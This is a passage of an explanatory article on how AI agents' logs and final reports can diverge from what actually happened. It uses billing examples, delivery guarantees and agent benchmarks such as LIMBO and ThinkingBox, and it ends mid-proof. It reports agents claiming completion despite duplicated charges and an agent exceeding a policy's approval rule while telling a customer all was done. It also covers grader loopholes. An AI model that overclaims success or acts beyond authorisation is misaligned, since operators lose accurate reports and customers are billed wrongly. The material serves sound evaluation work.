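# Gaps between an AI agent's action logs and its actual effects in the world

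## What an agent's records show and where they are written

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other computer systems through tool calls, which are short structured requests to do things such as charge a card, send an email or delete a file. Software called the harness runs the model in a loop, passes on each call and returns the result. An effect is a lasting change outside the agent, such as the charge itself or the email in somebody's inbox. The people who oversee agents rarely look at effects directly. They mostly read either the action trace (also called the log), where the harness keeps the tool calls and their responses, or the final report, in which the agent says what it did. Both are records of messages, while a charge is a row in another company's database. That row can differ from the messages about it even when the model and every program involved have worked as designed.

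Suppose an agent must charge three customers, A, B and C, $100 each and then email the finance team. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) uses nearly the same job (bill two or three customers for an invoice, notify finance) as one of twelve task templates in LIMBO, a set of simulated services for testing what agents do when an action fails in an unclear way. The charges to A and C go through, but the charge to B times out. Whether B appears to have paid depends on which record one checks, so this section follows that charge through each record.

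### The path of one charge

The model calls a tool by producing text that gives the tool's name, such as "create charge", and its arguments, such as customer B and $100. The harness stores that text in the conversation. Information about what happens afterwards reaches the model only if the harness passes it on, also as text.

Many harnesses forward the call using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the message format. The harness sends a request with an ID, the tool's name and the arguments, and a tool server returns a result with content and a flag, isError, that marks failures. The harness can log both messages. The standard recommends logging tool usage for audit and setting a timeout on each call, but a harness that keeps no log still complies. Even a careful harness has nothing to log about events beyond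 the tool server.

The tool server is the program that turns the agent's request into one the payment service accepts. Whoever runs it may keep a separate log, in a different place and format. MCP has a feature for sending these log messages back to the harness, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates it and points developers to the server's own error output or to OpenTelemetry, a standard for following a request across several programs. The same July 2026 revision documents how to attach a shared trace identifier to each request, which lets an investigator match the two logs if both sides used it. The tool server's log contains the calls but not the conversation that led to them, and MCP no longer has a session to link one call to the next. From that log alone, two identical charges to B could be a retry or payments for two separate invoices.

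Suppose the timeout happens in the client library, the code inside the tool server that talks to the payment service. After 30 seconds without an answer, the library raises an error, the tool server wraps it in a result with isError set to true, the harness writes "timed out" into the trace, and the model reads it. That entry comes from the caller's timer, not the payment service, and means only that no answer had arrived within 30 seconds.

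The harness also has a timer and could have logged much the same timeout line by itself. Under the base rules of the Model Context Protocol, a timeout raised inside an SDK is a purely local error with no assigned code, and implementers should make sure it can't be mistaken for an error from the other side. Anyone reading a trace should therefore first find out which component's timer produced a timeout, because that determines how far the request is known to have travelled.

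The isError flag does little to show whether a failed call had an effect. The Model Context Protocol uses the same flag for failures of an outside service, invalid inputs and broken business rules, and describes them all as feedback that a model can use to correct itself and retry. That suits a date in the wrong format, where nothing has happened yet, but a timed-out charge gets the same flag even though the money may have moved.

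Client libraries also retry calls automatically, below the level that the trace records. Li tested a layer that imitated common client defaults by silently repeating a call up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a rate-limit response. Among episodes with an injected fault, the share in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Whenever the service had carried out an action but its response was lost, the layer repeated the action before the model saw any result. The trace shows only one call, though the library's debug log would show every attempt if someone had enabled it.

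Requests from the library to the payment service cross a network with proxies and load balancers, some of which keep access logs. An entry in one of these logs is good evidence that a request passed through, but not that the service did anything with it. *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) makes the same point about acknowledgements, the messages that confirm receipt, since a system may acknowledge a message and then ignore it because it is overloaded, or crash an instant later.

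The payment service logs the request when it arrives, sends the charge to its database for storage, and logs the response it sends back. The service cannot detect whether that response reached the library. Its records of the charge to B may look ordinary, showing a request, a charge and a confirmation sent.

At the lowest layer, the database commits a row with customer B, $100 and a time. A service's record of such committed effects is an effect ledger, and it is better evidence of whether B was charged than any record from the layers above. But unless the caller sent the information along, the row doesn't show who or what ordered the charge, or whether it came from one instruction or two.

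The connection between the harness and the tool server can also break. Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol let a client resume an interrupted response. Under the July 2026 revision, a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and the client must issue it again as a new request with a new ID. The protocol's *Streamable HTTP* rules require the server to treat a closed stream as a cancellation and send no further messages about that request. The server should also stop work as soon as practical, but this does not cancel a charge already sent to the payment service, and a late confirmation of that charge cannot reach the trace under the old ID.

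One intended charge can appear as two log entries even when nothing has gone wrong. The Model Context Protocol's announcement of the revision (2026) describes how a tool can need a confirmation or a missing detail in the middle of a call. The server then returns a request for input, and the client retries the original call with the answer attached. The log now has two requests with two IDs for one charge, so counting entries is an unreliable way to count charges.

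### Report, trace and effect

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give a compact way to state the problem. They describe a tool call by four things: the action *a*, the response *r*, the state of the world before the call, *S*, and the state after it, *S′*. A tool is atomic, in their definition, if and only if the response faithfully encodes the change:

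*r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*)

An action trace contains *a* and *r*, but the states *S* and *S′* are in the payment company's database. Reading the trace would be enough if the tools were atomic, and most software for agents assumes this, as Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out. They call the path that returns *r* the response channel and the path that changes *S* to *S′* the effect channel, and distributed systems separate the two by design.

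The final report is one step further away. The model composes it from the actions and responses in its context, so the report takes over whatever was wrong there and may add errors of its own. Any two of the three can match while the third differs, as the charge to B shows:

| What matches | Final report | Action trace | Payment service's ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report and trace | "B was not charged" | Charge to B timed out | One $100 charge to B |
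| Trace and ledger | "All three customers charged" | B's card declined | No charge to B |
| Report and ledger | "All three customers charged" | Charge to B timed out, no later check | One $100 charge to B |

In the top row, everyone accurately reported what they could see, except that a timeout was treated as a failure. An operator who acts on the report will bill B again, and B will pay $200. The report's match with the trace adds little confidence because the model wrote the report from the trace.

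The case in the middle row is the easiest to catch, because a reader who opens the trace finds the declined card. In the bottom row, the report is true, but the agent had no grounds for it. The agent could write the same sentence after a request that never arrived, and then B would owe $100 that finance believes it already has.

Agents often report success when something has gone wrong. In Li's main experiment, which covered nine recent models, 1,279 episodes ended with at least one duplicated effect, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them.

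### What delivery guarantees promise

Engineers have fixed terms for how often a message arrives, and they are worth keeping apart from terms for how often something happens.

At-most-once delivery means that a request arrives once or not at all. Networks sometimes duplicate messages on their own, so sending a request only once does not guarantee this. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe a receiver that keeps a list of the identifiers it has already seen and discards any repeats.

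At-least-once delivery means that a request arrives but may arrive more than once. The sender keeps a copy of the request and sends it again whenever a timer expires before an acknowledgement comes. In practice, the sender gives up after some number of tries and returns an error, so delivery is not fully guaranteed. When the transport itself delivers a request twice and the caller sees no error, the term is redelivery.

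Combining the two methods gives what the textbook calls exactly-once delivery. The message may still not arrive, but it will not be delivered more than once. If no acknowledgement comes back, the sender learns that delivery *probably* failed.

B, by contrast, cares that the charge happens exactly once, however many requests the library sends. This is called an exactly-once effect. The simplest way to achieve it is to use an idempotent action, which has the same effect whether it is done once or several times. In the billing job, marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but repeating a $100 charge bills the customer again unless the service accepts an idempotency key, an identifier it uses to recognise repeated requests.

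### Why the caller cannot tell

When the library's timer runs out on B's charge, either the request never arrived, or the service charged B and the confirmation went missing on the way back, which is called a lost acknowledgement. Saltzer and Kaashoek say that the sender has no way to determine which occurred, and they call the dilemma intrinsic to communication systems.

The classic argument is the two generals problem. Two armies will win only if they attack together, and their generals can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes an hour but can't count on the other until a reply comes, and the other can't be sure the reply arrived. If some fixed exchange of messages could guarantee a joint attack, the sender of the last message to get through would attack even if it had been lost, because he couldn't tell the difference. The plan must therefore work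 without that message, and by the same reasoning without the one before it, until no messages remain and the generals have never agreed on an hour. *Some Constraints and Trade-offs in the Design of Network Communications*, by E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber, presented the proof in 1975, with two groups of gangsters instead of armies. Jim Gray named the problem in 1978.

More confirmations therefore cannot remove all doubt about the charge to B. If the library acknowledged the acknowledgement, the same uncertainty would arise at the payment service about that message instead. The result rules out only a scheme under which both sides are always certain, so the library or the agent may still query later whether a charge to B exists and get an answer.

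A later question can also come too early. Li distinguishes five hidden outcomes of a write: absent, committed, late, partial and duplicated. A timeout fits at least the first three. "Late" means that the request is still on its way when the caller gives up, and takes effect afterwards (a late commit), so that a check made in between finds no charge. Li calls two outcomes *s* and *s′* observation-equivalent for a response *o* when

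P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*)

and every read made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. An agent facing such a pair has nothing to reason from, however capable it is.

Li tested whether the agents could tell if a timed-out write had committed. In matched pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in whether the write had committed, the agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs. Two independent runs of the same world matched 82% of the time. The agents did not detect whether the write had committed, because the response contained no information about it.

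### Five ways a trace can mislead

A trace that faithfully records every message can still give a wrong picture of the effects, in five ways.

- An effect is logged but absent. The mail service accepts the email to finance, the harness logs a success, and the service crashes before sending anything. Slow jobs offer another route. An MCP extension lets a server answer with a task handle, a token for work that is still running, even if the client did not ask for one. A harness that files the handle as a success has logged a charge that does not exist yet.
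- An effect is present but logged as failed. This is B's charge after a lost acknowledgement. It can also follow an explicit error: in one of LIMBO's faults the service carries out the write and then answers with HTTP 500, the general code for a server error.
- An effect is present twice but logged once. Either the client library retried silently or the transport delivered the request twice. Under redelivery the trace shows a call and a success, with no error to make anyone look further.
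- An effect is present but unlogged. Suppose the agent bills its customers by running a script, and the script also emails each of them a receipt. The trace has the command and whatever the script printed. Labels on tools do not close this gap. A tool server can describe a tool as read-only, but the Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat such descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.
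- An effect is different from what was logged. A wrapper passes the number 100 to a service that counts in cents, and B pays $1. Or the agent bills all three customers in one batch and only some of the charges go through. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues note that a service may return HTTP 200, the normal code for success, when it has applied only part of what the caller asked for.

It is much less clear how often each of these happens in live systems. LIMBO injects its faults deliberately, so Li's percentages measure what agents do after a fault has occurred, not how often real charges time out.

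### Who relies on these records

Operators, the people who run the agent day to day, use the trace to decide whether to retry, refund, restart the job or leave it alone. For B, both obvious choices are risky, because retrying may take $200 and leaving it alone may take nothing. Operators can't tell from the entry "timed out" which choice is better.

Auditors later check whether the books are right and who authorised what. A trace helps them establish who authorised an action because it contains the instruction and the call. To check the books, they need a record that the agent's side did not write, and a way to match it to the trace item by item, which is called reconciliation.

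Evaluators decide whether an agent is good enough to release, buy or trust with more responsibility. If they score it by its final report, they will count most of the duplicates in Li's experiment as successes. Checking the end state is better but still incomplete, because an agent that charges B twice and refunds one charge leaves the correct balance. Li counts this as a failure because B was still charged twice.

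The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients show the inputs before sending them. An approver in the billing job sees "charge customer B $100" and agrees. After the timeout, the agent tries again and the approver sees the same prompt. The right answer now depends on whether the first charge went through, which the inputs on the screen don't show.

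## Building a test that measures the gap

To measure how often an agent's logs disagree with its effects, a tester needs a record of the effects that doesn't come from the agent. Few live services make that easy to get, so researchers build simulated services and keep the database themselves.

### The procedure

In the earlier billing job, an agent must charge A, B and C $100 each and then email finance. A test of this job needs six steps.

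1. Fix the starting state. Every run begins with the same customers and no charges, because a charge left over from an earlier run would look like one the agent had just made.
2. Limit the ways the state can change. The agent gets only the tools the tester supplies, and nobody else writes to the database during the run, so every new row comes from that run.
3. Keep an effect ledger inside the simulated service, where the agent cannot read it. The ledger needs an entry for each charge at the moment it commits, including charges that the agent later refunds.
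4. Inject faults at the service. To lose an acknowledgement, for example, the service commits the charge to B and withholds its answer. A tester who merely writes "the call timed out" into the prompt bypasses the client library and the harness, either of which might have repeated the call.
5. Repeat each run, since a model may act differently when it gets the same job twice.
6. Compare the trace and the final report with the ledger, action by action.

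The last step gives two rates: how often the ledger contradicts trace entries, and how often it contradicts claims in final reports. Ambiguous entries need a separate count, because an entry that reads only "timed out" is consistent with the ledger whether or not the charge went through.

### ThinkingBox

ThinkingBox is Microsoft's test environment for agents that serve a simulated customer or employee through business software. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a fictional bank and a fictional consulting firm. It follows most of the procedure but does not deliberately lose or falsify tool responses, and when a tool fails, the agent receives the error.

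Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* (2026) describes a test in which a traveller wants a quiet hotel room. At the start, the booking's list of special requests is empty and a support ticket is open. A second language model plays the traveller and gives the booking reference only if the agent asks for it. To pass, the agent must add the request to the booking, close the ticket with the right resolution code and change nothing else. Microsoft wanted to catch agents that confirm the request while the list stays empty.

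Each attempt gets fresh server processes loaded with the same initial records. When the conversation ends, the harness collects the changes through reserved tools that the agent never sees. A program then computes a hash of the final database, a short fingerprint that changes if any field changes, and compares it with the fingerprint of the expected database. The order of the tool calls does not matter. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, write the verdict as a product of checks,

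*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

where each *c* is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it does not. One wrong, missing or extra change is therefore enough to fail an attempt.

Only 30 of the tasks also grade what the agent tells the user. On the other 477, an agent could make the right change, tell the traveller it had failed, and still pass. A ThinkingBox score therefore measures whether the agent made the requested change, but for most tasks it doesn't measure whether the agent reported the result accurately.

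The scores also depend on how testers treat failures the agent didn't cause. Li, Ko and colleagues count API and system errors as failed attempts. OpenEnv, an interface through which others can run the ThinkingBox tasks, reports infrastructure failures separately. Anyone comparing two published scores should check which rule each is based on.

### Passing once and passing every time

Microsoft ran every model 20 times on every task. In the first results, for 12 models, the share of attempts that passed ranged from 4.66% for Mistral-Large-3 to 65.36% for GPT-5.4. The paper extended the comparison to 18 models, with Claude Opus 5 on top at 66.50%, and Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* (2026) added Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.16%. Behind similar averages, the models differ greatly in how often they repeat a success:

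| Model | Attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once (of 507) | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 453 | 38 |

GPT-5.4 passed 334 tasks, two-thirds of the benchmark, on some attempts and failed them on others, so one run on those tasks would not have reliably predicted the next. Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher average than Claude Opus 5, but the number of tasks passed on every attempt stayed at 241.

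Pass^*k* is the chance of passing *k* times in a row, and it can be estimated in more than one way. Microsoft's posts use the share of tasks that passed all 20 recorded attempts, which is 25.25% for GPT-5.4. Li, Ko and colleagues raise each task's pass rate to the 20th power and average the results, which gives 30.62% for the same model. A task that passed 19 of its 20 attempts counts as zero under the first method and as 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, under the second. Their paper does not seem to apply its formula throughout, since its 47.53% for Claude Opus 5 matches 241 of 507 tasks, so it is safer to compare the number of tasks that passed every attempt.

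### What the failures were

Microsoft sorted the failed runs by what their traces contained. Averaged over the first 12 models, 77.5% were tool-usage failures, in which the agent met an error, an unmet precondition or an empty lookup and did not recover. Another 12.1% made a wrong change, 7.9% gave an incomplete, contradictory or premature response, and 2.5% never attempted the required change. The updated shares in the paper are 79.9%, 10.3%, 7.0% and 2.9%. Each run gets only one label, and the labelling program checks for tool-usage failures first, so a run that hit an unrecovered error and also updated the wrong record counts only as a tool-usage failure.

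These figures don't measure how often logs are misleading. A tool-usage failure gets its label because the error is in the trace, and in most wrong changes a reader who knows the policy could find the bad value among the logged arguments. Microsoft's second post describes a hotel task in which company policy requires a manager's approval before a change to a $1,450 booking. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, closed the ticket and told the traveller it was done. The agent had broken the rule, but the trace, the report and the records all agreed about what had happened.

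Another analysis by Li, Ko and colleagues comes closer to measuring what a hurried reader would miss. They examined 121,680 valid attempts by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed, and counted the failures that looked finished. In 67.24% of the failures, the agent ended with a completion message and no question, had made at least one state-changing call, and had received no explicit error in its last tool response.

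An overseer needs to know what share of the runs that looked finished had failed. The published numbers give a lower limit. There were 53,697 failures that looked finished and 41,827 successes, so even if every success looked finished, 56% of the finished-looking runs (53,697 of 95,524) were failures. The share would be lower for the best models, because the pool includes some weak ones. The figure also applies to a reader who looks only at surface signs, and many of the failed runs had an error earlier in the trace that a closer reader could have found.

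### LIMBO

Li designed LIMBO for the case ThinkingBox leaves out, in which the response itself gives the agent wrong or incomplete information. Its six simulated services handle social posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment, and they copy the awkward features of real services. The mail service's Sent folder can lag two minutes behind, one social platform can't list posts, and in the standard version only billing and one other platform accept idempotency keys.

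Each of the twelve task templates marks certain writes as places where a fault may strike, such as the second charge in the billing job. The fault then hits that call at the service, whichever model or harness sent it. There are twelve fault modes:

| What the agent sees | What the service did |
|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing |
| Timeout | Carried out the write and lost the response |
| Timeout | Carried out the write 90 seconds after the request |
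| Timeout | Carried out the write between 40 seconds and 2 hours later |
| HTTP 500 error | Nothing |
| HTTP 500 error | Carried out the write |
| Timeout on a batch | Carried out the first half |
| Success | Carried out the write twice |
| Temporary unavailability, with advice to retry | Nothing |
| Rate limit | Nothing |
| Lasting outage | Nothing |
| Rejection because a field has a new name | Nothing |

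The first two rows are one of Li's matched pairs of worlds. In both, the agent receives the same response, byte for byte, after the same simulated delay. An agent that always retries is right only in the first world, and one that never retries is right only in the second. Either could look competent if tested in only one world, so testers need both to distinguish skill from luck.

Keeping the two worlds alike takes some care. For example, the agent's first attempt to charge B may have a malformed amount. If the fault were applied to that request, one world would have to record a charge that the service would never have accepted. LIMBO therefore returns the ordinary rejection and saves the fault for the next valid call. It also derives every random detail of a world, including the length of any delay, from the task, the targeted write and the fault, so all models face the same worlds. Time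 is simulated, and any request still in transit at the end of a run completes, as it would in reality.

At the end, the agent fills in a structured report with a status and a list of operations it is unsure about. A program compares the report with the ledger, without using a language model as a judge. It records an overclaim if the agent reports completion when the task failed or a duplicate remains.

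Li also ran 31 checks on the test itself, using scripted agents whose correct results he could work out beforehand. For instance, a script that always retries should create duplicates only in worlds where the first write takes effect, and it did. A duplicate in any other world would have meant a bug in the fault injector or the ledger, and any score for a real model would have been suspect. LIMBO reruns episodes that end in an error from the gateway to the model, and its fault statistics exclude episodes in which the agent never attempted the targeted write.

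### Why the final state is not enough

If an agent charges B twice and refunds one charge, B's balance ends up right, but B may have paid an overdraft fee in between. Li's definitions distinguish this case from a clean run. For each required effect *j*, let *r* be the number of times it should happen, *x* the number of times it committed during the run, and *ℓ* the number of those commits still in place at the end.

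- Task success: *ℓ* ≥ *r* for every effect, and the run damaged no unrelated record.
- Exactly-once success: task success, and *x* ≤ *r* for every effect.

Only committed effects can still stand at the end, so *ℓ* is never larger than *x*, and exactly-once success therefore forces *x* = *ℓ* = *r*. For the charge to B, where *r* is 1, there are four simple cases:

| What happened | *x* | *ℓ* | B's net payment | Task success | Exactly-once success |
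|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged once | 1 | 1 | $100 | Yes | Yes |
| Charged twice, one refunded | 2 | 1 | $100 | Yes | No |
| Charged twice | 2 | 2 | $200 | Yes | No |
| Never charged | 0 | 0 | $0 | No | No |

A grader that checks only balances or charges still in effect cannot distinguish the first two cases, because *x* appears only in the ledger. Comparing the whole final database, as ThinkingBox does, would catch the refunded duplicate if the billing service keeps refunded charges as rows. It would miss a duplicate post that the agent published and then deleted if the platform keeps no trace of deleted posts.

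The third case shows a weakness in the task success measure itself. B has paid $200, and the task still counts as done because the measure only requires that enough charges remain in effect.

### Errors in the checker

Even with a perfect ledger of effects, a hand-written program still has to decide whether they are the ones the user asked for. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the success checkers of three benchmarks for simulated robots. A language model read each task's instruction and checker code, proposed situations in which the two might conflict, and built them in the simulator. A second model then judged the rendered images without seeing the code. The audit found 61 defects in 49 of the 142 tasks. Forty of the defects let an unfinished task pass, and 21 failed a task that the robot had completed.

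Sixteen of the defects came from checkers that read an indirect signal instead of the physical state. In one task, the robot must place a mouse on a stand. The checker tested whether the mouse was near the stand horizontally and whether the gripper had received the command to open. It reported success while the fingers still held the mouse, 21 cm above the stand. This is the same mistake as seeing a tool call in a log and concluding that it took effect. The repaired checker measures whether the fingers still press on the object, and it counts a success only if the conditions hold for a full second. Grading a late commit also requires waiting, since a ledger read too early may not show a second charge yet.

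Repairing the checkers changed up to 9.1% of a robot policy's verdicts but did not change the ranking of the policies on any benchmark. The original checkers may therefore be adequate for choosing between two systems, but they are less reliable for measuring a system's success rate.

Software checkers seem especially prone to missing effects that nobody requested. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs from two benchmarks by hand and tested whether the checkers caught the changes. In one task from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, the agent sends payment requests to coworkers who owe a share of a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so that one coworker got two, and the run still passed. The checker matched requests to coworkers by name, which merged the duplicate with the original, and it didn't count the requests.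 Adding a one-line count of the requests fixed this. Repeating a write created extra records in 5 of the 16 task templates, and the checkers missed them in 2 of those 5.

WorkArena, which tests agents on business forms in a browser, checks for changes to the wrong fields but stores the warning in the web page. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the warning. When the checker ran once after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. A test therefore has to keep its ledger of changes where nothing in the run can erase it.

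Abrich chose the edits after reading the checkers' code, so these counts prove that the holes exist but don't measure how often agents make changes that the checkers miss. Abrich also runs a company whose open-source software includes tools for checking automated actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides independent evidence that unrequested changes are common. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks, and 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also made a change the user had not authorised.

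Checker errors matter most when mismatches are rare. If the true mismatch rate is *p*, the checker misses a share *m* of the mismatches, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the clean actions, then the measured rate is

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

With *p* and *f* both at 1% and *m* at zero, the measured rate is almost 2%, and about half of the reported mismatches are the checker's mistakes. A tester should therefore inspect reported mismatches by hand before publishing a low rate. The tester should also check the clean results by planting known duplicates and omissions and counting how many the checker finds.

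### What a clean sample allows

Suppose a tester checks *n* actions against the ledger and finds no mismatch. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is *p* and the actions are independent, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 clean checks the bound is 1%, and an agent that makes 10,000 charges a month at that rate would get 100 wrong. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean checks. If the checker misses a third of all mismatches, 300 clean checks count as only 200, and the bound rises to 1.5%.

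For *n* = 20, the same equation gives 13.9%, so an agent that passed a ThinkingBox task all 20 times could still fail it about one time in seven.

All of this assumes independent checks, and test runs rarely are. When Abrich applied one edit to several variants of a task, every variant got the same verdict in 107 of 109 groups, so three variants were worth little more than one. Li corrects for this by replacing *n* with an effective sample size,

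*n* / (1 + (*m̄* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m̄* is the average number of runs per task template and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same template. If 300 clean checks come from 12 templates, 25 each, with a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is about 52 and the bound is nearly 6%.

The correction is large in Li's data. GPT-6 Astra created no duplicates under the faults that an immediate check can resolve, in what works out to about 212 episodes. The simple upper bound on its duplicate rate would be 1.4%, but Li's adjusted interval reaches 9%. An overseer who samples a live agent faces a similar problem if all the checks come from one customer, or from one afternoon when nothing timed out.

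### Rates in live deployments

None of the studies above reports how often an agent's log or final report disagreed with its effects in a live deployment. Microsoft's tasks are synthetic. To estimate a live rate from LIMBO's figures, one would multiply how often each fault occurs at a given service by how often it leads to a mismatch, then add up the results. LIMBO supplies only the second number, which depends heavily on the fault. The strongest models duplicated a write in 0.5% of episodes after a lost acknowledgement and in 74% under redelivery. Two companies using the same agent could therefore have very different rates if their networks fail in different ways.

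The closest figure we have to a natural rate comes from unedited AppWorld runs that Abrich examined. Of 249 runs from 2024 in which the agent created a payment request, the agent sent an identical request again in 29, and the database ended up with two identical requests in 6 (2.4%). These agents are now two years old, and they were working in simulated apps.

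## Deciding whether an action took effect after a timeout or error

When the charge to B times out, the agent can send it again, look for an existing charge and send another only if it finds none, wait before looking, ask a person, or stop and report that the outcome is unknown. The right option depends on what happened to the first request, which the agent can't tell from the timeout.

### The five options

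The table shows how many times B ends up paying $100. It assumes that the billing service's list of charges is always up to date and that the service does not accept idempotency keys, which the next section covers.

| Option | Request never arrived | B charged, confirmation lost | Request still in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Read back at once, retry if there is no charge | 1 | 1 | 2 |
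| Wait until the request must have finished, then read back and retry if there is no charge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask a person who can find out what happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and report uncertainty | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Retrying at once is safe only if the first request has had no effect and never will. A rate-limit refusal normally meets that condition, but a dropped connection does not. General advice on errors often treats the two alike. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, class both as temporary failures, for which their software can tell the model that a retry "is expected to succeed". Building this advice into an inference engine, the software that runs a model, raised the success rate of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by 14.2 points on the explicit errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures. They add that repeating a call is appropriate only when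 repetition is safe. The same advice could therefore help an agent that fetches data but lead one that charges cards to bill someone twice.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, a test of the single decision that follows a timeout, turn the condition into a rule. Let *o* be what the agent has observed, *c* what the service guarantees, and *W*(*o*, *c*) the set of all situations compatible with both. Without a key that protects the original request, a retry is justified only if

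for every *w* in *W*(*o*, *c*): the first attempt has ended in *w*, and it had no effect in *w*.

The rule forbids a retry if the evidence is compatible with even one situation in which the charge exists or may still go through, however unlikely that situation is. A company might reasonably take a small risk of creating a second internal ticket, so the rule is better read as a test of whether the evidence supports a retry than as a complete policy.

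Liu and colleagues separate good decisions from lucky ones by replaying every decision in three hidden situations: the request failed permanently, it is still running, or it committed but does not yet appear in the lookup. A blind retry creates a duplicate in the last two. Stopping leaves the job undone in the first but never creates a duplicate, so a score that counted only duplicates would favour an agent that always stopped.

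The agent should read back the result when the lookup returns current data and the first request can no longer be running. If the request may still be running but the service guarantees a maximum processing time, the agent should wait that long before reading back. Without such a guarantee, it should ask someone who can see the service's records. Stopping makes sense when nobody can answer in time, or when doing the action twice would be worse than not doing it. An agent that stops should report which charge is uncertain so that someone can follow up.

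To choose between these options, an agent or its operator needs facts about the service that no response to the charge will supply. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, list several, of which four matter most here:

- Whether a lookup shows only the current state or also what became of a particular attempt.
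- How long a committed change can take to appear in the lookup.
- How long an accepted request can take to commit. A retry may have a different limit, and its clock starts when the agent sends it.
- Whether a reply means that the service has finished the request or only that it has received it.

Even with these facts, some cases have no safe way to finish. Zhu and colleagues tested four recovery policies on 37 simulated cases, giving them all the same information about how each service could behave. Each policy could certify completion in only 28 cases.

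### What agents do after a timeout

Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) tested the choice on 81 software-engineering templates, using matched pairs like those in LIMBO. According to Li's summary, the five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key. Sun left out delayed visibility and partial commits, so status queries look more reliable in that study than they would be at a service whose lookups lag.

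Li added the harder cases. The table shows the share of LIMBO episodes that ended with a duplicate for six frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7) and two weaker ones (MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini).

| Fault | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error, although the write went through | 8% | 47% |
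| Late commit, 90 seconds after the request | 56% | 70–71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models handle lost acknowledgements well because they nearly always read back before acting. They are less careful with server errors, and the weaker models often take an HTTP 500 as proof of failure. In one trace, GPT-5.4 mini emailed an announcement, received a 500, and sent the email again without checking the Sent folder, although the first email had already gone out.

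Model quality matters much less for late commits. It doesn't matter at all for redelivery, because the duplicate already exists by the time the agent sees an ordinary success. The rate presumably stays below 100% because some writes in LIMBO are harmless to repeat or carry a key.

Checking before retrying, the agents' usual precaution, can fail to prevent duplicates on late commits. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It checked the recent posts, found nothing, published again, checked the list again and marked the job as completed. The original post went up 90 seconds after the first request, creating a duplicate. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault on the same post, asked the simulated on-call operator instead, and ended with one post. Across the six agents, duplicate rates on late commits ranged from 25% for Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

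These rates come from LIMBO tasks, which all end with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, the duplicate rate on faults that a read-back can resolve rose from 4% to 7% for the frontier models and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones. The agents were not more cautious with irreversible writes such as emails. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated these without checking in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 6.3% for reversible writes, a difference too small to be conclusive.

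Asking a model what it would do after a timeout is a poor substitute for observing what it does during a task. Liu and colleagues presented GPT-5.4 with a timeout and a lookup that found nothing, then asked it to choose between retrying, stopping, waiting and leaving the matter unresolved. In one version of the prompt, it chose to retry in 56% of calls when that option was listed first and 78% when it was listed later. In another of their single-decision tests, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 calls, but it duplicated 65% of late commits in LIMBO. Although the tasks and settings differed, a model that makes one cautious decision can still send another write later in a long job.

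### Why reading back cannot be enough

Li proves that no amount of checking solves the problem of late commits if there is no limit on how late they can be. The proof compares two cases in which a charge without a key times out at time *t*₀. In the first, the request never takes effect. In the second, it takes effect at *t*₀ + *δ*. The agent can read, pause and reason as much as it likes, but its actions can depend only on what it observes.

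1. Suppose the agent's procedure always completes the job in the first world within some time *T* after the timeout.
2. No charge will appear there by itself, so the agent must send a second request by *t*₀ + *T* at the latest.
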